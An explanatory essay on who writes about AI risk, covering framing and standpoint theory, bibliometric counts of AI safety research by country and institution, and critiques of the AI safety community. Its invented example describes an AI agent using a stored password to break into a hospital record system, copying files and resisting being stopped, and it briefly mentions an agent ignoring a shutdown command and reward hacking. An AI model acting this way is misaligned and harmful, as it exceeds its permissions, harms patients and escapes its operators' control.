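# Who Writes About AI Risk, Where They Work, and Which Failures They Study

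## What does it mean to say that authorship shapes AI risk narratives?

AI risk covers the harm that artificial intelligence systems could cause, through their own behaviour or through how people build, sell and use them. Company researchers, academics, civil servants, campaigners and journalists all write about it, and they disagree about which harms matter most. Some write about systems that escape human control, others about biased decisions, surveillance or fraud. An AI risk narrative is an account of how such harm could happen, including the cause, the victim, the steps between them and usually a remedy.

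The claim that authorship shapes AI risk narratives can mean several things, some nearly trivial and others very hard to establish. Critics have long complained that the best-known narratives come from a few countries and institutions, and they suspect, perhaps rightly, that other people would have listed different dangers.

### One event, four accounts

An invented case helps explain the vocabulary. A software contractor asks an AI agent to collect billing records from a test server. The agent is a program built on a language model, and it can run commands and use other software with little supervision. It finds a stored password, uses it to enter a public hospital's patient-record system, and copies files there. Staff lose access to the records for six hours before anyone can stop the agent. The company that built the language model is headquartered abroad.

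Four writers accept all of these facts and still tell different stories. They differ in framing, the choice of which parts of a problem to present as important. In *Framing*, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) described it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. On his account, writers can use a frame to define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though a given text need not do all four.

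| Account | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A system acted against its operators' intentions and they could not stop it | Training that rewards finishing the task | Developers release systems they do not understand | Monitoring and shutdown methods, slower development |
| Corporate negligence | Patients lost privacy and care | An agent with too much access, a badly kept password | Firms saved money at patients' expense | Audits, fines, liability |
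| National security threat | A commercial tool can disable a hospital | Weak defences around essential services | The state left its citizens exposed | Cyber defence, limits on who may use capable models |
| Dependence on foreign technology | Investigators need a foreign company's logs to learn what happened | No domestic supplier | The country gave away control of a public service | Domestic models, stricter purchasing rules |

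All four accounts could be true at once. Each focuses on a different failure mode, a specific way in which an AI system or its use in society leads to harm, and each would call for different research. Each also suits a different policy audience, the government, regulator or international body that the writer hopes to persuade or inform. A health regulator can fine a contractor but has no say over how a foreign company trains its models, so a writer addressing that regulator has a good reason to give the negligence account, whatever she privately thinks about loss of control.

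Framing can change decisions. Entman cites an experiment in which Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. 72 percent chose the safe option when it was described as saving 200 people, but 22 percent chose it when it was described as 400 people dying. Omission can matter as much as wording. Entman writes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news offered two remedies, war now or sanctions with war probably later, while negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was outside the acceptable debate. He also warns that a frame in a text may not influence its readers. An experiment on individual choices is also weak evidence about how a ministry sets its research budget.

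### A chain of four links

The full claim is that who writes about AI risk affects what gets emphasised, which affects what funders and governments take up, which in turn affects what researchers study.

Researchers count who writes about AI risk by choosing a set of publications, recording the authors' affiliations and reporting the share from each country or institution. These counts describe the population of authors but don't measure their opinions.

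To show that authorship affects what a text emphasises, one has to compare texts by different kinds of author, matched as closely as possible in date, genre and purpose. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifesto-like texts. In the first, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that AI could wipe out humanity and calls for development to be halted or strictly regulated. In the second, the investor Marc Andreessen presents regulation as an obstacle to growth. The third is the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose members want technology to serve marginalised communities and want people to be free to refuse harmful systems. The texts differ in emphasis, but Oldenburg and Papyshev chose them because they represented opposed views of risk, and left geography, demographics and professional background to future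 research. All three texts come from people or organisations based mainly in the United States (DAIR has members elsewhere), so country of work is unlikely to explain the difference.

It is harder to show that a government took up a narrative. Similar phrases in a narrative and a later government strategy suggest influence, but the ministry may have invited the writers because it already agreed with them. Dated drafts, records of meetings and interviews with officials would help show which happened. There is some reason to expect influence. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that where people draw the boundary of a discipline affects who reads and works with whom, and which researchers the public and politicians treat as experts. If AI safety researchers focus on catastrophe and treat bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal, governments that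 ask for a safety expert will tend to get someone who studies catastrophe. This is plausible, but it is an argument from the sociology of disciplines, without data on whom any government consulted.

To show that a narrative changed what gets studied, we would need to count projects, grants or papers by failure mode before and after a funder or country adopted it, and preferably compare them with those of a funder or country that didn't. Research topics also follow the technology. Once agents can break into computers, more papers will cover it, whoever writes the narratives.

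Evidence for one link in the chain does not establish the next. Authors in one country may emphasise the same failures as authors elsewhere. They may emphasise very different failures but have no readers in government. A minister may use a narrative in a speech without changing what the ministry funds. Influence can also run in the other direction, because funding determines who can afford to write about AI risk.

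### Six meanings of "authorship"

Another hypothetical researcher grew up in Kenya, trained as an economist, works in London for an American company and writes in English for officials in Brussels. A study that sorts papers by institutional address would probably file her under the United Kingdom, or under the United States if the company gives its head office address, and neither label would show her nationality.

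These attributes would affect a writer's work in different ways, if at all. Her nationality might affect it through early experience and loyalty. The country where she works determines the law she lives under, the grants open to her and the systems she sees in use. Her employer pays her, gives or withholds access to internal evidence, and may have a view on what she publishes. She learns methods and a sense of what counts as a result from her discipline. Language limits what she can read and who can read her, and her intended readers affect which remedies seem worth proposing.

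Critics often conflate distinct complaints about how employers, professional backgrounds and places shape AI risk assessments. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collects several of them. Researchers fear that companies concentrate on risks that are fairly easy to address. Experts may fail to recognise risks outside their own experience. Assessments are also said to dwell on the Global North and miss problems in the Global South, loosely the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Responding to one complaint may leave the others unresolved. For example, hiring a Kenyan economist does not address the complaint about employers, and it may do little about the complaint about place if she left Kenya at eighteen.

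Varying one attribute while holding the others constant is difficult. Allaham and colleagues gathered 42,853 news articles from 27 countries, all in English, which removes one source of difference between countries. But in a country where few people read the news in English, an English-language outlet may write for foreigners and an educated minority, in which case the intended reader changes along with the country.

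### Why an author's position might matter

Feminist philosophers of science have long argued that a person's position affects what they know. In *Situated Knowledges*, Donna Haraway (1988) argued that all knowledge is a view from somewhere in particular, and she called the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere the "god trick". She rejected relativism, the idea that all views are equally good, as another form of the same trick, a claim to be everywhere equally that relieves people of answering for what they say. She located objectivity in partial views whose holders admit where they stand, which opens those views to criticism. She also warned against romanticising the less powerful, whose standpoints are not "innocent" and need the same examination as anyone else's.

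Standpoint theorists turned this into a more definite claim. In *Why Standpoint Matters*, Alison Wylie (2003) distinguishes a social location from a standpoint. A location is a person's place in a structure of power, and its material conditions, kind of work and available concepts systematically shape and limit what that person knows. People achieve a standpoint by thinking critically about their location and how it affects their knowledge. This leads to what Wylie calls the inversion thesis, that people whom a society marginalises and others dismiss as uninformed may know some things better than the privileged do. She insists that standpoint theorists must not assume that all members of a group share an essence, or claim that a marginal position automatically brings better knowledge.

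In the hospital case, a night clerk who kept the wards running on paper for six hours would know about failures that the model's developer never hears about, but she would not know from that experience why the agent used the password.

In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993), Sandra Harding (not the Harding who wrote with Kirk-Giannini) is mainly concerned with where questions come from. She takes an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, in which women's work caring for bodies and homes frees men in ruling groups for abstract work, and the caring comes to look like nature instead of labour. Anyone who starts from women's lives will ask who assigned them that work and how it affects the economy or the state, though the answers may well lie in what policymakers do. Harding's larger point is that ordinary scientific checks can catch one researcher's prejudice but are too weak to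 catch an assumption that virtually the whole research community shares. She uses the term "strong objectivity" for a standard that would also examine those shared assumptions.

This gives a reason to look for blind spots in work on AI risk, but no data about where they are. Wylie leaves open which features of a person's social location matter to a given inquiry. Nationality may turn out to matter less than employer, or not at all.

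Agenda-setting theory deals with how news coverage affects readers. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not definitely decided how to vote in the 1968 presidential election. They asked each voter to name the key issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying, and compared the answers with the content of nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts. The correlation between the emphasis in major news items and the voters' judgements was .967; for minor items it was .979. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters' priorities matched the news as a whole better than the news about the party they leaned towards. McCombs and Shaw drew on the political scientist Bernard Cohen's idea that the press often fails to shape people's opinions but does influence which issues they think about.

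Those correlations are less decisive than they look, because McCombs and Shaw's tables list only five main issues, and a high correlation comes easily with so few points. McCombs and Shaw said themselves that the correlations did not prove an effect. They answered the suggestion that the media were following the voters by noting that none of the nine outlets originated in Chapel Hill, but they could not rule out that voters and editors were both responding to the same war and the same crime. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe how later work widened from the prominence of issues to the prominence of their attributes, which brings it close to framing. Applied to AI, the wider version covers which part of AI risk a government thinks about, as well as whether it thinks about AI risk at all. Officials and grant-makers, unlike most voters, have their own advisers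 and sources, so the size of any effect on them needs separate evidence.

### Two objections

One objection is that an argument's origin does not show that it is false. Philosophers call the mistake of assuming otherwise the genetic fallacy. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), uses the example of smoking bans. Nazi Germany introduced one, but that history does not weaken the overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful. Likewise, if an engineer at an AI company reports that an agent ignored a shutdown command, other people can repeat the test, and once they have, her salary is irrelevant to whether the report is true.

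Often, though, nobody can repeat the test. *The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. We cannot evaluate all the positions it has searched, so we trust its move because we know what sort of process produced it. Forecasts about AI systems that do not yet exist are similarly hard to check, so the forecaster's incentives and habits of thought are fair evidence about how much weight to give the forecast. Andrew Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, goes further, concluding that criticism based on a claim's origins can be valuable even when it is, in some sense, fallacious.

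The objection also applies to only some criticisms. Saying "this risk is false because Californians wrote about it" commits the fallacy, but saying that the writers have left something out does not, because every item on an incomplete list can be true. A critic who makes the second charge still has to name the missing failure mode and show that it deserves attention, which she can't do just by pointing out where the authors live.

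The other objection is that authors may cluster where the technology and the evidence are, as seismologists do in Japan and California because earthquakes are common there. If a few companies build the most capable models, and only their staff and close partners can examine them in detail, we would expect authors to concentrate near those companies even if their research had no national or corporate slant. Even a strong correlation between where people work and what they emphasise would then be weak evidence that authorship shapes risk narratives, because access to evidence could produce both.

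Access to AI systems is a strong explanation for why some authors study what happens inside a model or during its training. It is a weaker explanation for work on harm that arises in use, because hospitals, courts and employers can adopt a system far from where it was built, and some risks, as Allaham and colleagues note, are visible only to users and affected communities. A useful comparison would be between authors who differ in country or employer but have the same access to the same systems. If their priorities still differ, access cannot be the whole explanation.

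### Three senses of "narrow"

People who call AI risk research narrow may mean that it covers few failure modes, comes from few kinds of author, or questions few assumptions. A body of work can be narrow in one of these senses and wide in another. For example, if five colleagues in one office wrote a catalogue that included all four hospital stories and dozens more, its coverage would be wide but its authorship would be very narrow.

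Coverage depends on how many categories of risk researchers study, how evenly their work is spread across them, and what counts as part of the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that AI safety should include any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. That definition includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation, so the field looks broad. Under a definition centred on catastrophe, the field looks much narrower, even though the literature is the same. Variety of authorship also depends on which characteristic is compared, since authors from twenty countries may all be computer scientists at large companies.

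Sandra Harding's shared assumptions belong to the remaining sense, and they can persist despite considerable diversity in the other two. Oldenburg and Papyshev report an earlier comparison of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany in which all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. They think each of the three camps in their own study also treats the technology's path as predetermined. This is hard to reconcile with their description of DAIR's members as people who think AI can be reshaped or rejected. Deciding whether everyone shares an assumption therefore takes more interpretation than counting countries, and the person who chooses the categories for counting may share the assumption too.

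## Which countries and institutions produce AI safety research?

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, counts AI safety research by country and institution. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that about 45,000 AI safety articles were published between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2 percent of all AI research. Thirty percent of them had an author at an American organisation, 12 percent at a Chinese one and 18 percent at a European one. Among the most-cited tenth of each year's articles, the shares were 44 percent for American organisations, 18 percent for Chinese ones and 17 percent for European ones.

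The newest figures cover 2019–2024 and appear in ETO's *AI safety*, part of its online tool, the *Research Almanac*. ETO last updated the tool's site in August 2026. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, covers 2017–2022.

| Years | Articles | US | China | Europe | US, top-cited | China, top-cited | Europe, top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 19% | 58% | 20% | 15% |
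| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 18% | 44% | 18% | 17% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | by country only | 30% | 16% | by country only |

The last total is the American count, 11,829 articles, divided by the American share, 21 percent. Germany has 5 percent in that edition, and the United Kingdom and India have 4 percent each.

Dividing a country's share of the top-cited articles by its share of all articles gives a rough measure of how often its work becomes highly cited. For 2018–2023 the ratio is 1.47 for the United States (44/30), 1.50 for China (18/12) and 0.94 for Europe (17/18). American and Chinese articles were therefore about equally likely to reach the top tenth, and the United States has more articles in that group because it published far more overall. The difference between 1.47 and 1.50 is within rounding error, since the published percentages are whole numbers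 and the true Chinese ratio could be anywhere from 1.40 to 1.61.

The newest edition includes article counts, which avoid the rounding. By those counts, 13.9 percent of American articles and 13.5 percent of Chinese articles are in the top tenth, compared with 19.4 percent for Australia, 12.7 percent for the United Kingdom and 10.2 percent for Germany.

China's share of safety articles is surprisingly small given how much AI research it produces. ETO's *The state of global AI research* gives China 25 percent of all AI articles in 2017–2022 and the United States 18 percent. In the same years, the American share of safety articles was more than twice the American share of all AI articles, while China's share of safety articles was about half its share of all AI articles. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) also finds that China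 has widened its lead over the United States in total AI publications since 2020. Total AI output alone therefore doesn't explain which country leads in safety research. Safety authors may cluster around the companies with the most capable models, which publication totals do not measure.

### Did the American share really fall?

The American share fell from 40 to 30 to 21 percent over three editions. These drops are surprisingly large because consecutive editions share five of their six years, so moving the share by ten points would take a very unusual new year.

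The American share may have fallen from 40 percent in the first edition to 30 percent in the second because many of the added articles have no author country on record. The total grew from 30,000 to 45,000 articles, but the American count grew only from about 12,000 to 13,500. China added about 1,800 articles and Europe about 2,400, which leaves over 9,000 additional articles without an American, Chinese or European author on record. Other countries are unlikely to have written that many. India, Canada, Australia and Japan, the largest producers outside those three groups, have fewer than 6,000 articles between them in all of ETO's 2019–2024 data.

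Most of the unexplained articles probably have no recorded affiliation. ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac explains that such articles stay in the overall total but may not count towards any country, which lowers every country's share. Such articles are common in the underlying database, the Merged Academic Corpus, which holds over 280 million articles from all fields. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus, 21 percent of those articles have no author data, and 28 percent of the distinct organisations have no country. Missing affiliations cannot be the full explanation, though, because China's share held steady. Either Chinese output grew fast enough to make up for them, or affiliations went missing more often from American articles.

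The American count fell from about 13,500 in the second edition to 11,829 in the third. The third edition replaces 2018 with 2024, which should have raised the total, because ETO reports that American output grew by 66 percent between 2019 and 2024. The underlying data must therefore have changed. ETO's change log for the corpus lists an October 2025 update to the data sources and to the software that matches affiliations with organisations. It lists no change to the classifier that decides which articles count as AI safety research. But an article must first be classified as AI research, and ETO has at some point replaced the model that does this.

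Neither the log nor the article on the 2018–2023 figures explains the drop. In the article, ETO wrote that American authors of top-cited papers had lost "a couple percentage points" relative to Europeans and that the change might be meaningless, but the published American figure had fallen from 58 to 44 percent. The remark makes sense if ETO was comparing the new figures with older ones it had already recalculated, though it doesn't say so.

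None of this is evidence that Americans write less AI safety research than they used to. A shift in China's favour is more plausible, because the newest edition, which uses a single version of the database, shows Chinese articles growing by 365 percent between 2019 and 2024. That figure is provisional, since ETO warns that data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete.

Conference counts can swing even more. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* cites figures from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) for papers on responsible AI, a label that usually includes fairness and privacy as well as safety. At selected conferences, the number of American papers fell from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while the number of Chinese papers rose from 322 to 812. American work is unlikely to have halved in a year, and a change in which papers or conferences the index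 counted could explain much of the swing.

### What counts as AI safety

ETO's *How we define AI safety* describes the field as research on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in real-world use, with few harmful side effects. This includes work on hostile inputs, explainability, alignment with human intentions, monitoring and unwanted bias. Public policy research usually doesn't qualify, and neither do research agendas, philosophical arguments about what fairness is, or most work on privacy. The definition also excludes indirect effects, such as AI destabilising certain types of government.

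ETO's count is a poor match for the people who write AI risk narratives. Of the four accounts of the hospital incident in the previous section, only the one about loss of control leads to research that ETO would clearly include, namely monitoring and shutdown methods. A paper proposing fines for the contractor, or one on the country's dependence on a foreign supplier, would probably count as policy. The count also includes much work unrelated to catastrophe. In its earlier edition, ETO found prominent clusters of safety research on data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and the detection of inputs unlike the training data.

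CSET defined AI safety differently in an earlier study of more than 15,000 papers. It divided the field into robustness, interpretability and reward learning, with no category for bias, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

For *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) searched titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus, a commercial index of mostly peer-reviewed work, for "AI safety" or "safe AI". Their 608 documents date from 1995 to June 2025. The United States accounts for 37 percent of them, the United Kingdom for 19 percent, Germany for 9, China for 8 and India for 4.

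Azmi and colleagues have about one British paper for every two American ones, while ETO has about one for every five. Missing affiliations are unlikely to explain the difference, since they would have to affect British papers much more than American ones. The wording of abstracts is a likelier reason. A paper on protecting an image classifier from hostile inputs may not use the phrase "AI safety" in its abstract, but ETO's classifier will often count it anyway. A phrase search finds researchers who identify with the field by name, and apparently many of them work in Britain. They may be the more relevant group for a question about risk narratives, although 608 documents is a small sample.

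A third approach is to search topic by topic. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, wrote separate queries for eleven areas, including fairness, reward hacking, AI ethics and AI policy, and adjusted them until about 90 percent of sampled results were relevant. They covered publications from 1985 to 2019 in three databases. They analysed growth by subject, not by country, and found that interpretability contributed most. There was no significant volume of work on AI policy until 2018. Their study is now mainly of historical interest because most of the literature is newer. More than 80 percent of Azmi and colleagues' documents date from 2020 or later.

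AI safety's share of research also depends on which papers are counted in the total. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to mid-2026, based on their titles and abstracts. It defines AI safety more narrowly than ETO does, putting fairness, explainability and truthfulness in separate classes. The model classed 4.2 percent of the papers as AI safety, and the share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. The overall share is higher than ETO's 2 percent despite the narrower definition because ETO divides by all AI articles, including much applied work that these conferences would not accept.

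### How reliable is the sorting?

ETO used a classifier to identify the 45,000 articles as safety research. To develop it, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety research or not. ETO reports a precision of 73.1 percent, meaning that people agreed with about three in four of the classifier's safety labels. Its recall was 79.8 percent, meaning that it found about four in five of the articles that people had labelled as safety.

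If both rates held for all 45,000 articles, about 12,000 of them would not be about AI safety, and about 8,000 safety articles would be missing. The total would still be roughly right, because the errors partly cancel. Country shares would be distorted only if the errors were more common for some countries than for others, and ETO's figures do not show whether they were. Precision may also be lower in practice, because staff drew some of the articles they labelled from safety-related conferences and workshops. Safety articles are rare in AI research as a whole, so the classifier has many more chances to include irrelevant ones.

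Better software would not entirely solve this. When other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of the same articles using the same definition, they agreed with the first reader only 75 percent of the time.

### Crediting a paper to a country

ETO uses whole counting, in which a paper counts once for every country with an author on it. In an example from ETO's documentation, a paper with two authors at the University of Texas and one at the University of Tokyo counts as one article for the United States and one for Japan. Fractional counting would give the United States two thirds of the credit and Japan one third. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) uses fractional counting for institutions, so an institution with two of a paper's ten authors gets 0.20 of the credit.

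Whole and fractional counting can give very different results. Suppose 60 papers have only American authors and another 40 each have three American authors and one British author. Whole counting credits the United States with 100 percent of the papers and Britain with 40 percent, while fractional counting credits them with 90 percent and 10 percent. Both results are correct, because whole counting measures how many papers a country's researchers took part in and fractional counting estimates their share of the authorship.

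Azmi and colleagues write that the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany account for over 65 percent of the output, which is the sum of the three countries' separate shares. That sum counts a paper with authors in all three countries three times, because each country gets full credit for it. They also report that the strongest co-authorship links are between these countries, so the true combined share must be lower, perhaps much lower.

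All of these figures refer to where authors work. ETO's table captions mention "author nationality", but ETO determines the country from the organisation listed on the paper. If an American professor moves from Texas to Tokyo, her new articles count for Japan. A high American share could therefore include many authors from other countries.

### Work that the databases miss

The Almanac includes only articles with an English title or abstract, and ETO says it has lost access to Chinese sources that earlier versions of its corpus covered better. It must therefore undercount China's output, by an amount ETO cannot measure. To match the American total in the newest edition, Chinese researchers would need to have published about 5,000 additional safety articles without an English title or abstract, equal to three quarters of the number ETO found for China. That is a lot, but ETO's data can't rule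 it out.

Bibliographic databases also index much influential writing about AI risk badly or not at all. Juric and colleagues noted in 2020 that much interesting work appeared only as preprints or in blogs and their comment sections, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had stopped publishing most of its research for security reasons. ETO's corpus does cover preprints, but it may never include a forum post, a company's report on its own model or a think-tank paper. This gap especially affects companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose reports on their own models reach a wide audience, are both missing from ETO's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles, on which the tenth company had 76.

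Many of the best-known forums, companies and think tanks are in the United States and Britain, so including their output would probably raise those countries' shares. Including the missing Chinese research would lower them, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

### Institutions

Carnegie Mellon University has the most articles in the newest edition (646), followed by Tsinghua University (588), the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (452) and Stanford (445). Google has the most of any company (363), followed by Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Tencent. Tsinghua has the most top-cited articles (145), but Google has the highest share, with about a third of its articles in the top tenth.

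These positions are unstable. In ETO's previous edition, Google was first, Tsinghua was fifth and every other institution in the top ten was American. Google's research output may not have fallen since then. The corpus does not link branches such as Google Research and Google Cloud Services to their parent company, so a change in how the software matches names could move Google several places.

Under ETO's broad definition, no institution dominates. Carnegie Mellon's 646 articles are a little over 1 percent of the total, and the ten leading institutions together produced at most 8 percent.

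Azmi and colleagues have a more concentrated list, with the University of Louisville and the University of Oxford first at 25 papers each, or about 4 percent. Louisville's position seems to depend on Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist there who has long warned about uncontrollable AI and is the most productive author in the data, also with 25 papers. The table lists the university's J.B. Speed School of Engineering as a separate institution, with 16 papers.

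Rankings also depend on how institutions are credited for papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts papers in two ways. When only the organisation that led a paper gets credit, the top three are MATS (a fellowship programme that pairs new researchers with mentors) with 48 papers, the Montreal institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. When every organisation with an affiliated author gets credit, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. The post says that its classifier was lenient towards non-corporate organisations, which inflated Mila's count.

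According to the same post, Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers, and the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10. The share of safety papers connected to the organisations and funders on the post's list fell from 5 of 9 in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the recent growth at these conferences has come from researchers with no detected link to any of them, although the search misses some affiliations.

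### Africa, Latin America and South Asia

Azmi and colleagues, who work at Malaysian universities, are among the few to measure how little of the research comes from underrepresented regions. African countries account for about 2 percent of their documents and Latin American countries for about 1 percent, or roughly a dozen papers and half a dozen. No country from either region appears in their top 20, which ends with Finland at seven papers. With numbers this small, one productive research group could double a continent's share. The search phrases were also in English and Scopus favours established journals, so local work in Spanish, Portuguese or French was less likely to appear.

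India is the exception among lower- and middle-income countries outside China. ETO credits it with 2,327 articles in 2019–2024, almost as many as the United Kingdom, after growth of 1,481 percent. Only 4.3 percent of India's articles are in the top-cited tenth, less than a third of the American rate. ETO compares each article with others from the same year, so the low share isn't due to the articles being recent. No other South Asian country is in ETO's top ten or Azmi and colleagues' top 20.

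### Research on existential risk

Most of the articles in these counts are about making systems reliable or fair. The literature on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects, is far smaller. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched the open database OpenAlex for "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk", which refers to dangers that could kill a large part of humanity or cause comparable harm worldwide. They found 3,437 documents before removing irrelevant ones, and used shared references to group the literature into ten clusters. One of these is AI, and others include climate change, pandemics and food security.

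Research on catastrophic risks grew from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Jehn and colleagues conclude that most of it takes place in the United States and the United Kingdom, and that a few authors wrote many of the articles. This is consistent with the strong British results in the search for "AI safety", but it covers all catastrophic risks together, so it doesn't measure who writes about AI.

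Their method also favours researchers who use the terms "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk". The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the first term in 2002, and a book he co-edited in 2008 made the second prominent. Researchers who study similar dangers under the heading of systemic risk or disaster science may never use either. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant literature is much larger than the literature that uses these terms.

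## Which communities shaped the idea of catastrophic AI risk, and how separate are they?

The idea that AI could cause a catastrophe is older than the field of AI safety. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the idea to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that machines would come closer to dominance as they became more efficient. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field, which emerged decades later, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI far more intelligent than people could end humanity. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, and five colleagues set out five engineering problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). One was reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

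### AI safety as an epistemic community

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the people who took up these arguments. All five worked at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one epistemic community, a network of people with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its ideas come from existential risk research, from effective altruism (a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money) and from longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a major moral priority.

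Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who wants to know whether the technology she is learning to build is ethical. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows online forums about the future of humanity. She takes a job building language models and, in her spare time, reads forum posts on how to make them safer. By then the same community has influenced her beliefs, career and reading.

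They describe four mechanisms that sustain the community. The first is online community-building through web forums and career advice. The second is forecasting when powerful AI will arrive, which gives others a reason to hurry. The third is research papers that turn the worry into technical problems people can work on, and the fourth is prize competitions that pay for work on questions the organisers choose. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried also helped by committing large sums in 2022 through his FTX Future Fund. The fund closed when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community kept growing.

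People inside the community agree with part of this account. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. Much of the growth came from deliberate recruitment and training. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* adds that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities, which freed them from academia's drawbacks but may have deprived them of some of its strengths.

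None of this is evidence that the community's beliefs are wrong, since cancer researchers also recruit students, hold meetings and award prizes. Showing that members believe in catastrophic risk because of these practices, and not because of the arguments, would require surveying newcomers before and after they joined, or comparing the community with a similar one. Ahmed and colleagues have no such comparison because they chose to describe AI safety in depth and left out the AI ethics community.

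The critics also write from within a community. The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. The issue's editors think that a small group of wealthy industrialists limits what mainstream computer science publications can say, according to Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Ahmed has since gone further. She describes a community that keeps reproducing its own urgency and is rooted largely in American hostility to China, according to the summary of the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*. Fear of China may well drive some recent arguments for speed, but it is a poor explanation of where the field came from, and her earlier study gives a different one.

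### Criticism from existential risk researchers

A related complaint came earlier from researchers at two leading existential risk institutes, Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field and rests on three beliefs: that people should use technology to move beyond present human limits (transhumanism), that we should seek the largest possible sum of wellbeing (total utilitarianism), and that the far future deserves overwhelming weight (strong longtermism).

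These beliefs affect which events count as a risk. Cremer and Kemp say that the techno-utopian approach defines an existential risk by how much future value would be lost, not by whether people die out. If humanity stopped developing new technology and ten billion people lived contentedly on Earth for a million years, that could count as an existential catastrophe, because a far larger and more advanced civilisation would never exist. Most people would probably find that a strange use of the word "catastrophe". Cremer and Kemp think most people do not share the underlying values, which they consider a serious problem for a field that claims to speak for humanity.

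Cremer and Kemp also report that the Future of Humanity Institute received money from Elon Musk and over $14 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that many safety papers acknowledge. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of it concerned existential risk. It had also given $55 million to set up CSET, whose ETO project produced most of the country counts in the previous section. The CSET grant shows how few funders supported both the research on catastrophic risk and the research about that research, though it is no reason to distrust the counts.

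Cremer and Kemp want the field to bring in a wider range of people and give the public more say in its policy recommendations. They also want researchers to separate the study of how a catastrophe might happen from the ethics of why extinction would be bad. That would let people who disagree about the value of future generations work on the same dangers.

In a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that the pair had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, and that they and their colleagues had disagreed about, among other things, whether funders would turn against them and their institutions. The account suggests that some researchers thought funding depended on what they published, but it comes from one side and doesn't establish that any funder punished anyone.

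Another member of the community replied that a field is bound to attract people who care about its subject. This commenter said that longtermists are overrepresented in existential risk research but people with other ethical views are overrepresented almost everywhere else, so everyone benefits from the division of labour. The commenter also thought "techno-utopian" was a misleading name for researchers who are often pessimistic about technology. A second commenter found many of the proposed reforms reasonable but thought the paper dwelt too much on space expansion and total utilitarianism.

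The division-of-labour reply works well for a small academic field, but less well once its members advise governments, because a minister who asks about the dangers of AI doesn't consult every other field to balance the advice. But people can worry about extinction within their own lifetime without being longtermists, so Cremer and Kemp's criticism of the definition doesn't apply to much of the concern about AI.

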